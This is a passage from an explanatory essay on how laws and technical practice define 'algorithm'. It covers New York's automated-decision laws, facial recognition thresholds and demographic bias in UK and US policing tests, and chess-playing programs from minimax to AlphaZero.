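The task force then gave up on a definition and proposed criteria for priority. Its diagram shows high-priority systems in the middle, lower-priority ones around them, and a dotted outer edge to mark uncertainty about what counts as an automated decision system. Several criteria concern effects, such as how much a system could affect someone's liberty or finances, how long the effects would last, and whether some groups might suffer more than others. Others concern the tool itself, including whether it uses machine learning and how complex its task is.

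Someone who holds the effects view would welcome the first kind and distrust the second. Levy and colleagues note that even explicit, rule-based formulae can play a significant role in public policy. Stanford Medical Center allocated Covid vaccines using rules that people had chosen, and those rules put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff. If complexity raises a system's priority, a short formula that cuts people's benefits may get lower priority than a complex system that schedules street cleaning. The task force did not say how much each criterion should count.

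Richardson proposes two definitions, which she developed in workshops with a group that included Meredith Whittaker, a former member of the task force. The broad one is for laws that only require officials to find out what systems are in use. It lists 25 things a system might do, including "calculating", so the spreadsheet could count if its total affected somebody. The narrow one is for laws that ban systems or impose heavy duties. It covers systems that use computation to aid or replace government decisions affecting people's "opportunities, access, liberties, rights, and/or safety".

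This division would have helped the task force, whose members were partly arguing about different jobs. It also covers things that a technical definition would miss. For example, Richardson applies the narrow definition to police gang databases, which might look like simple lists of names, but being on one can change how the police treat a person.

The city now publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools under another law, Local Law 35. A spokesperson said the March 2026 list included a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). But the city still relies on agencies to report their own tools. An agency that doesn't think of its spreadsheet as an algorithmic tool is unlikely to list it, so the old disagreement over the definition may continue within each agency.

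### New York's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 is narrower, because it covers only hiring and promotion. An employer in the city who uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives the statutory definition. The tool must be a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

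The earlier Local Law 49 covered algorithms "including those derived from machine learning", so machine learning was only an example. Local Law 144 leaves out the word "including", which makes its list of techniques a condition. The law probably doesn't cover a recruiter who guessed the 3 in the spreadsheet, but it probably does cover one who took the 3 from an analysis of past employees, if the ranking counts for enough in the decision.

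The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined "substantially assist or replace" in a rule that took effect in July 2023. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the phrase applies when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 per cent and references 30 per cent. The score outweighs each of the other criteria, so the law applies. If the employer combines the interview and references into a single "recruiter's assessment" worth 60 per cent, the score is no longer the heaviest criterion. On a literal reading, the law no longer covers the tool, although every candidate's final score is unchanged.

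Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the department's proposed rule seemed to cover only tools that replaced human judgment entirely or predominantly, although the city council had also meant to cover tools that substantially assist people. Employers typically don't use these tools to make the final decision, so the research institute feared that the law would miss many of the people whom software scores. Much the same objection applies to the adopted rule, which treats assistance as substantial only when the tool counts for more than any other factor.

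In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. Among the 32 companies they reviewed, the auditors found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post their audits.

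Poor inspection explains some of this, since the auditors found far more than the department did. But the definition probably also makes inspection harder. A company that has posted no audit may be breaking the law, or it may have no such tool, or its tool may count for slightly less than the interview. An applicant cannot tell which is true, because the answer depends on how the company weighs its criteria.

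### Three objects under five definitions

The definitions differ widely on the recruiter's spreadsheet formula, a newest-first feed and a credit score. All three involve algorithms in the technical sense. The spreadsheet multiplies, adds and sorts, the feed sorts by date, and the credit score typically comes from a model fitted to records of past borrowers.

The table includes two definitions besides those in the three laws. One is from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, which Lum and Chowdhury quote. It covers a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". The other is Richardson's narrow definition, which she says can also apply to private companies.

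| Definition | Spreadsheet formula | Newest-first feed | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 49, for city agencies | Covered | Covered if staff use it to decide what to deal with | Covered |
| Federal bill of 2019 | Covered if job applicants count as consumers | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Local Law 144 | Covered if its numbers come from data analysis and it outweighs the other criteria | Not covered | Covered only if an employer gives it that much weight in hiring |
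| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if it rejects people without human involvement | Normally not covered | Covered if a refusal follows automatically |
| Richardson's narrow definition | Covered | Depends on what is in the feed | Covered |

The credit score is the easiest case, because every definition can cover it. Even here, whether a lending decision is solely automated under the GDPR depends on how the bank uses the score. If an employee weighs the score against other facts and sometimes lends to people with poor scores, the decision is not solely automated. If the employee has always followed the score, it is hard to see what the employee adds, and Davenport expected disputes in this situation.

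Under the two broadest definitions, the spreadsheet counts as an algorithm for much the same reason as the credit score, since both help somebody decide. Local Law 144 separates them by where the numbers came from. One could defend this distinction because a person who picks the number 3 can be asked why, whereas a number from past records may reflect old prejudices that nobody has noticed. But a recruiter's guess can reflect prejudice too, and an applicant rejected because of a guess is no better off.

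Under the effects view, whether a newest-first feed needs regulating depends on where it is used. On a photo-sharing site it probably does not. If a city's housing department lists repair requests newest first, and the staff never reach the bottom of the list, a family that reported a broken boiler in November may still be waiting in January. Richardson's definition would cover the housing list, because the order affects people's safety. Local Law 144 would not cover even the recruiter's inbox, because sorting by date is not derived from any of the four techniques the law lists.

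Small effects on many people are harder to classify. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that minor decisions can add up, for example when price discrimination makes some groups consistently pay more. If a shop's software charges one customer 50 pence extra on each of 200 orders a year, no single decision affects the customer significantly, but together they cost £100. A rule that applies to one decision at a time, as Article 22 does, will tend not to cover this cumulative loss.

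### The objection that "impact" needs defining too

Critics of the effects view can fairly reply that "impact" is no clearer than "algorithm", and that people can often see an impact only after it has happened.

Lawmakers have long experience with one rule about effects. European law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin, for example. The organisation's intentions are irrelevant, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. The same wording covers a biased recruiter, a badly written form or a trained model, so nobody has to define an algorithm to apply the rule.

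He also describes its weaknesses. The person who complains has to show that the practice falls disproportionately on a protected group. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 420 of 1,000 female applicants. The pattern is clear from the totals, but each woman refused sees only her own case, and the bank may not have compared the totals. The bank can also defend itself by showing an objective and reasonable justification, and whether it succeeds depends on all the circumstances. The rule also doesn't help people whom a system sorts into a new category that doesn't match ethnicity, sex or any other protected characteristic.

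The effects can take years to appear. In 2014 Boston's public schools adopted a system that assigned pupils to schools closer to home, partly to address decades of segregation. In 2018 researchers found that it had made segregation across the city's schools worse, according to Richardson. Boston learned of this because it had commissioned an evaluation, which she says most government systems lack.

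Somebody also has to choose what to measure. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from Data & Society, describes impacts as measurements that people construct, and examines cases where those measurements missed the actual harm. A tool in Santa Clara County, California, predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the next year, so that the county can house them first. Levy and colleagues point out that a young person may cost little now and suffer more in the long run, and that women, immigrants and minorities may cost less for reasons unrelated to their need. The tool might therefore look successful to an assessor who measured the money saved but not to one who measured unmet need.

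These problems are serious for a rule that waits for proof of harm, but less so for a rule based on what is at stake, which people usually know beforehand. People can tell without four years of data that a system for assigning school places affects children's opportunities, or that a loan refusal matters to the applicant. A legislature could use the stakes to decide which systems are subject to requirements such as record-keeping and audits, then use the records to look for harm. Local Law 144 partly follows this plan, since it starts from decisions about jobs and requires audits, but its conditions about technique and weight leave some tools uncovered.

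The kind of harm also differs by sector, which is why Zuiderveen Borgesius recommends sector-specific rules over a general law on AI. For hiring, rule-makers can compare rejection rates, but for sentencing they have to consider years in prison.

A rule based on stakes covers harmless tools used in important settings, a drawback that some members of the New York task force saw. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to average three interview marks would have to commission an audit unless the rule made an exception, and each exception would renew the argument about which calculations are simple enough to ignore.

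Davenport offers a more modest rule that avoids much of this. He recommends that nobody give an algorithm, advisory or determinative, data that would be unacceptable in an equivalent manual process. For example, a risk assessment in Broward County, Florida, asked defendants whether a parent had ever gone to jail. It is hard to imagine a judge accepting a prosecutor's argument that a man deserves a longer sentence because his father went to prison, so under this rule the form should not include the question. An inspector can apply the rule before anyone uses the system, without defining "algorithm" or measuring an impact. But the rule would miss a firm that used postcodes to screen out an ethnic group, because a postcode looks acceptable on a paper form.

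## Facial recognition: which part is the algorithm?

When a police force searches for a face, it relies on a trained model, several hand-coded procedures, a threshold that somebody chose, and at least two people who look at the result. People have called nearly all of these "the algorithm".

### From a photograph to a name

Suppose a shop's camera records a thief and an officer submits a still from the footage. The software first has to find the face. If it cannot locate the eyes, some systems let an operator mark them by hand.

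A trained model then turns the face into a list of numbers. Russell Webster calls this list a numerical template in a summary of a parliamentary briefing. The training algorithm has already adjusted the model's weights so that two photographs of the same person usually give similar lists. The software compares the new list with the stored lists of known people, gives each comparison a similarity score, and sorts the scores.

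Real lists are long, but three numbers are enough to show the idea. Say the thief's list is 6, 2, 9, and the score is 20 minus the total of the differences.

| Person in the database | Stored list | Total difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5, 2, 7 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 17 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 7 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 15 |
| Carl | 1, 8, 4 | 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 | 4 |

Adam is the thief, and Ben looks like him. With a threshold of 16, the police get only Adam's name. If somebody lowers the threshold to 14, the police also get Ben's name. If somebody raises it to 18, the police get no names. The model, the lists and the scores are the same in all three cases.

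If the police had never photographed Adam, the software would return Ben, an innocent man, as the best match at a threshold of 14. The officer who submits the still usually cannot know beforehand whether the thief is in the database.

In Britain, an operator then verifies the matches and passes them to investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office.

### False alerts in a crowd

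Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use for this. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, NPL (2023) put the chance of a false alert at 1 in 6,000 at worst, and the chance of recognising somebody on the list at 89 per cent.

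At that rate, a crowd of 60,000 leaving a football ground would set off about ten false alerts. If 100 wanted people were in the crowd, the police would get about 89 correct alerts, so most alerts would be right. If only two were, the same software with the same settings would produce about two correct alerts, and roughly five out of six alerts would point to the wrong person.

Police in Western Australia reported far fewer errors. Their five-month trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced about 230. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Nine errors among all the faces scanned is about one in 153,000, but if the trial's 122 arrests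 accounted for all the correct alerts, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7 per cent.

### What NIST calls an algorithm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. Its *FRTE Demographics* page lists each "algorithm" by name and submission date. An algorithm here is a finished product that contains a trained model.

In this usage, the threshold, which determined whether Ben became a suspect, is a condition of the test rather than part of that product. NIST sets a threshold for each algorithm so that they all have the same overall false match rate, which in one set of tests was three in every 100,000 comparisons. It can then compare how often each algorithm makes false matches in different groups.

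NIST's announcement of its 2019 study similarly separated the algorithm "at the heart of the system" from the application built around it and from the data that people put in (passage reproduced in Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). Other testers use the terms more loosely. NPL's later reports use "algorithm", "technology" and "software" for the same commercial product.

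When a police force announces a new algorithm, it is hard to know what has changed. The supplier may have found a better way of adjusting the weights, which is a new training algorithm. It may have kept the old method and trained on more photographs, which gives a new trained model. Programmers may have changed the matching rule, for example by changing how it scores the differences between lists. Or the force may have bought the latest version of the supplier's package, which could include all of these changes or only a redesigned interface.

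### What NIST found

For the 2019 study, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four collections. It measured false negatives, where the software fails to link two photographs of the same person, and false positives, where it links photographs of two different people. A false positive can do much more damage. NIST's Patrick Grother pointed out that a false negative might only mean trying again to unlock a phone, but a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

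To measure false positives, NIST takes pairs of photographs of different people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, and counts how many pairs score at or above the threshold. Matching the pairs makes the test harder, because strangers who share these characteristics tend to look more alike. According to the summary that Explore AI Ethics (2019) reposted, the main result was that groups differed much more in false positives than in false negatives. Many but not all of the algorithms showed these differences.

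*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, highlights six suppliers whose search algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives across demographic groups. It argues that nobody could reduce bias if it were inherent in the technology. This is a good argument against condemning every product, and also a reason to ask more of anyone who buys a worse one.

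By 2022 bias had decreased, but NIST found it hard to measure by how much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. One difficulty is choosing a statistic, because a supplier can do well on one and badly on another. NIST's current table, last updated in March 2025, divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and measures the differences between groups in several ways. One column gives the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's. Others compare the worst group with an average, or measure how widely all the groups are spread.

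Searching a large database magnifies small differences in false match rates. Suppose the chance of a false match in one comparison is one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another. In a search of 10,000 photographs, if every comparison carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent, for the first group and about 9.5 per cent for the second. NIST warns that this calculation does not work for every product, because some do not search by making separate comparisons and sorting the results.

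Overall accuracy has kept improving. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains" and identifies using a legacy algorithm as a risk, one that British police have encountered.

### The British police database

British police use face recognition software from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, roughly 25,000 times a month. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a test it had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

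NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers placed custody-style pictures of the volunteers among nearly 180,000 real custody photographs, which included about equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, Black and White people. They then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

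With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Without a threshold, though, it also returns a name when the right person isn't in the database, so the results at different thresholds are more informative. The last four columns below give the proportion of searches for someone not in the database that returned a name anyway, grouped by who was in the submitted photograph.

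| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all | False match, White | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match about one time in ten for a Black woman and one time in 2,500 for a White person. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software correctly identified only 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3 per cent of the White ones and 86.9 per cent of the Black ones. Raising the threshold therefore replaced a racial difference in false matches with one in missed matches.

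A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the photograph. So NPL also worked out who those strangers would be. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top false matches. When the testers weighted the searches to reflect who the police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent, while Black men's rose from 12 to 16 per cent and White men's from 4 to 29 per cent. NPL concluded that the mix of people in the submitted photographs, which an inspection of the software alone would miss, can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

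### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from official documents that police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year, since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the proportion of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent.

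At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with potential matches to 3,500. These figures don't show how many of the lost leads were useful. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven correct matches in a hundred, which suggests that many of the lost leads were worthless. However, the volunteers' photographs were generally good. Blurred stills from a shop camera probably score lower even when they show the right person, so the police could lose more genuine matches at a high threshold than the testers did.

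The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police were using. But the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the rate of correct matches at the police's setting at over 99 per cent, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. In NPL's results, only thresholds in that range reach such a high rate, and the differences in false matches there are large.

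The Home Office's main response was to buy a different product, from Idemia. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the same test with the same volunteers, though this software scores matches on a different scale. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong one scored more than 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group. Outside that range, results again differed between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4 per cent of the Asian volunteers and 92.5 per cent of the Black volunteers.

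The Home Office's November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), calls the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". That fairly describes the test at a well-chosen threshold. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and the photographs that police submit are often worse, so the gap may be narrower in use or may disappear. Forces can start using the new software in 2027. The government also plans a law that would require independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

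Officially, the people who check the matches protect the public in the meantime. *Summary* stresses that the algorithm makes no decisions, and that investigators must find other evidence before acting on a match. Bot Mutiny reports that an inspection in 2026 found that some investigators did not know this rule, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on the results. Some users had submitted blurred photographs or photographs with several faces.

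### In the data or in the algorithm?

In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the "historical bias in the algorithm". Many engineers would object that the bias is in the data, because a learned system reproduces the patterns in its examples, and that the algorithm would treat everyone alike if it learned from better photographs.

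There is some support for blaming the data. NIST says that false match rates can vary between groups because the training photographs included too few people from one of them. The model then tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from that group, so more of those pairs pass a single threshold. Bad photography can also cause missed matches, for example when a camera under-exposes dark skin or points at the wrong angle for a very tall person. This is also a data problem, but it lies in the photographs given to the finished model, so retraining might not fix it.

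The training algorithm also affects what a model learns from a given set of photographs. Suppose a company has photographs of 90 people from one group and 10 from another, and training could produce either of two models. The first makes mistakes on 2 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. The second makes mistakes on 9 of the 90 and 1 of the 10. A training algorithm that minimises the total number of mistakes will select the first model, which makes 7 mistakes to the second's 10. One that minimises the average of the two groups' error rates will select the second. Its error rate is 10 per cent for both groups, while the first model's is about 2 per cent for one group and 50 per cent for the other.

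The data are the same in both cases, but somebody chose what to minimise. The first rule mentions neither group, yet it favours the larger one. More photographs of the smaller group would probably help, so people who blame the data are often right about one remedy, but they are wrong if they conclude that the choice of training algorithm is neutral. Hill's comparison with a can opener has the same weakness.

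Martin Erwig, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, draws a different line, between algorithms that people write and algorithms that machines learn. His essay *Let's Stop Treating Algorithms Like They're All Created Equal* responds to a Pew Research Center survey, which found that 58 per cent of Americans thought computer programs would always reflect their designers' biases. Erwig objects that Pew asked only about tasks such as screening job applicants, where he takes the algorithms to be machine-learned, and then reported the result as if it applied to all programs.

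For Erwig, the important difference is that people can read and correct what other people write. If a dish is too salty, the cook can find the line in the recipe and reduce the salt. A learned model is a mass of numbers with no apparent meaning, and nobody can point to the one that caused a mistake. He concludes that the only way to change its faulty behaviour is to train it again on new data, which may introduce new biases. (His written algorithms include recipes, which Knuth and Hill both reject.)

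This distinction is useful, but a face search contains both kinds. People wrote the training algorithm, the comparison and the sorting, and only the model in the middle is learned. Erwig is right that nobody could have opened Cognitec's model and found the weight responsible for a false match. Yet the police chiefs sharply reduced the bias without retraining anything, by changing one readable number. Their trouble was with the drawbacks of this change, which people judged to be too great.

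### What each view points to

On the textbook view, a search contains several algorithms. One finds the face, another calculates the list of numbers, and others compare the lists and sort the scores. Each ends with a result, so each passes Knuth's test. The threshold is an input. The training algorithm is separate, because it finished running before the police bought the software.

In the mathematical view, it is unclear whether a model's weights are part of the algorithm or an input to it. If they are part of it, retraining the model creates a new algorithm every time. If they are an input, the old and new versions can be the same algorithm working on different numbers, much as binary search stays the same when the list changes. Gurevich's postulates allow either description, so anyone describing the model has to specify which one they are using. In either case, we can learn little about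 the new version by testing the old one.

People who take the system view would include the custody photographs, the threshold, the operators and the investigators in the algorithm. This fits the British evidence well, since the harm depended on all of these and on whom the police chose to search for. On this view, "the algorithm" is a poor name for the part the Home Office replaced.

The effects view starts with what happened to people. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Porcha Woodruff was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking in the United States while eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. By March 2026 the country had at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind. The same article describes how staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted or banned customers because of bad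 matches, including an 11-year-old girl, whom they searched. Federal regulators barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years without having to decide which part was the algorithm. Britain's police chiefs had no reports of wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

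Some of the disagreements in the British case are about words. In The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), police and crime commissioners speak of "inbuilt bias", while the Home Office admits to errors "on some settings". Both descriptions fit NPL's table. The commissioners mean the model's scores, which do not depend on the threshold, and the Home Office means the list that reaches an officer. If each side named the part it meant, they would agree on this point.

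Cognitec says that later versions have significantly reduced bias, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals home office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9. If Cognitec is right, it is responsible for the old model's scores, and the Home Office is responsible for keeping that model so long. The chiefs' council is responsible for going back to the lower threshold when it knew who would bear the extra errors. It might argue that the leads solved serious crimes and that officers caught the mistakes, but it would need evidence of how many leads were right and how often officers checked them.

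## Game playing: must an algorithm guarantee the right answer?

A face search can run exactly as its programmers wrote it and still return the wrong person. Some computer scientists would not call such a procedure an algorithm. Samuel Rebelsky of Grinnell College in Iowa argues this in *Watching terms lose their meaning*, a post on his website. He tells students that an algorithm is a clear, unambiguous and terminating set of instructions. His examples are binary search and Quicksort, which people can prove correct. When he looked into news stories about biased algorithms, he found that the supposed algorithms were rules that another program had generated, mostly from examples. He would call them heuristics, rules of thumb that often give a good answer but do not guarantee the right one. He writes that real algorithms are "provable and readable" and heuristics are "approximate and obtuse".

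Rebelsky agrees that many of these heuristics are badly biased and that someone should be held accountable for them. He concedes that he has lost the argument over the word "algorithm", even within his own profession, and wonders whether to rename what he considers real algorithms "Adas", after Ada Lovelace.

His own definition does not mention correctness, though. The toy spam filter's scoring sum is clear and unambiguous, and it ends, yet it will misjudge some messages. A guarantee of correctness is therefore an extra condition. Chess is a good test of it because every position has a right answer.

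### A perfect procedure that nobody can run

In a simpler game, two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The game can be solved by working backwards from the end. A player who faces one or two sticks wins by taking them all. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player who faces four or five can leave three, and so wins. The same reasoning shows that the player to move loses if the number of sticks is a multiple of three and can win otherwise.

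The same method works for chess because the rules declare a draw when a game makes no progress. The method first marks every checkmate as lost for the player in check. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this step until no new marks appear. The remaining positions are draws.

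This procedure meets all of Knuth's criteria, but it would take far too long to run for chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A computer that marked a billion billion positions a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to mark them all, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

People have worked backwards to solve chess endings with few pieces. According to *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a theory of computing blog, Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev used a supercomputer at Moscow State University to tabulate perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and no program of the time would have found many of those moves without the tables. Looking up a move in the tables counts as an algorithm even by Rebelsky's stricter standard. But a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so a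 program has to play most of it some other way.

### Looking ahead and guessing

A chess program usually chooses a move by looking a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the six resulting positions by counting material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A positive score means White is ahead.

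| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −9 | +5 | −9 |

Black will presumably choose the reply that is worse for White, so the program rates each move by its lower score and plays B, which has the best worst case.

Now suppose that in the position scored −2, White could give checkmate on the next move. Black would avoid that position and choose the other reply to A, which leaves White three pawns ahead. A was therefore the better move, and a program that searched one move further would have played it. The program followed its rule correctly but chose the worse move because its scores were only estimates.

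Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a leading chess program, worked at the time. It scored positions by dozens of features that people had designed, such as the safety of the king, and it saved time with several kinds of shortcut. One is alpha-beta pruning. Once the program knows that B secures at least 0, it can stop examining C as soon as it sees the −9, because the other reply cannot rescue the move. This shortcut never changes the result. (Knuth himself published an analysis of it, with R. W. Moore, in 1975.)

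Another shortcut, null-move pruning, assumes that passing the turn would be worse than making the best available move. That is usually true, but in some endings every available move harms the player who must move, and the program may then discard the best line of play. Stockfish therefore combines shortcuts that are guaranteed to preserve the best score with others that are not. If an algorithm had to guarantee the right answer, the program would stop being one when somebody switched on null-move pruning, which would be an odd distinction.

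### An algorithm for what?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, used chess to make a more general point. By his account, the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians see some truths through insight that no algorithm, or at least no practical one, could supply, and that minds therefore do not work by algorithm.

Dennett replied that an algorithm may "happen" to achieve "something it cannot be advertised as achieving". Chess programs are superb at reaching checkmate, although no practical algorithm is guaranteed to reach it. They still succeed by running an algorithm, but it is one for "playing legal chess" that does very well against strong opponents. In the same way, a brain might run an algorithm for staying alive that also happened to make its owner good at recognising mathematical truths.

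Dennett allows that he may have missed part of Penrose's argument, but his point about chess doesn't depend on that part. "Playing legal chess" is an easy standard to meet, since a program that chose legal moves at random would meet it. The toy program above can be described more fully as an exact algorithm for picking the move with the best worst-case score two moves ahead, and anybody can check its choice by hand.

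A specification counts only if somebody can state it without pointing to the program. Otherwise every procedure would be an exact algorithm for whatever it does, and the guarantee would be worthless. A sorting program with a bug, for example, would be a perfect algorithm for producing badly sorted lists, but nobody could state that specification without first studying the bug. "Best worst-case score two moves ahead" can be stated independently, and a program that accidentally let Black choose the higher score would fail to meet it.

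The chess program therefore has the kind of guarantee Rebelsky wants, but only for the score, not for the outcome of the game. His complaint is strongest on this point, because a court's risk program may calculate a defendant's score exactly as specified even if the score poorly predicts who will reoffend.

The contrast between "algorithm" and "heuristic" is as old as artificial intelligence. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND Corporation report, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a system for finding proofs in elementary logic. Unlike the "systematic algorithms ordinarily employed in computation", they wrote, it relied heavily on heuristic methods like those people use. A systematic method could list every possible proof, shortest first, and would eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, though this might take longer than a lifetime. The heuristic method was faster but might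 fail.

With J. C. Shaw, they then programmed a computer to run the system and reported the results in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The computer followed its heuristics as exactly as it would have followed long division. A procedure can be both heuristic and exact because its steps can be precisely specified without being guaranteed to reach the goal. Dennett accordingly sees no contradiction in writing of "heuristic" algorithms.

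### AlphaZero, its dice and its clock

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) sorts strong chess programs into those built around a classical search, those that combine a trained network with a search, and those that use a network without a search. Recent versions of Stockfish use a network to score positions but still search largely in the classical way. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a network with a search.

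The network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search then runs simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet scored. The network scores it, and the program includes the value in the average for every move along the way. At each step of a simulation, the program favours moves with a high average value, a high probability and few previous visits. When the search stops, the program plays the move it has visited most.

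A simplified rule scores each move as V + P√N / (1 + n), where V is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of simulations so far, and n is how many of them tried this move. Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.9 and a sacrifice 0.1, but simulations keep returning 0.1 for the quiet move and 0.3 for the sacrifice. After 16 simulations, the program has tried the quiet move 12 times and the sacrifice 4 times, so it would play the quiet move if it stopped there. After about 60 simulations, it has tried each move equally often. After 100, it has tried the sacrifice roughly 60 times and the quiet move 40 times, so it plays the sacrifice.

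AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, running 800 simulations for each move. The training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to move its values closer to the game results and its probabilities closer to the search's visit counts. The updated network then improved later searches.

Averaging also explains why a network that makes mistakes can guide a good search. In the toy tree above, the single bad estimate of −2 settled the rating of move A. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel out when a program averages over many positions, whereas the older method passes the largest error to the top of the tree.

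*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. If perfect play leads to a draw, as experts believe, the six losses show that AlphaZero does not always find the right move.

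AlphaZero uses randomness mainly in training, where it adds noise to the network's probabilities and picks moves at random, in proportion to how often its search visited them, to vary its play. In matches it normally plays the most visited move. But against a version of Stockfish with a fixed book of openings, DeepMind's team randomised some of AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeating the same games, and it lost more often as a result. The steps are exact in both cases, whether the random draw is part of the algorithm, as Haigh holds, or outside it, as Gurevich does.

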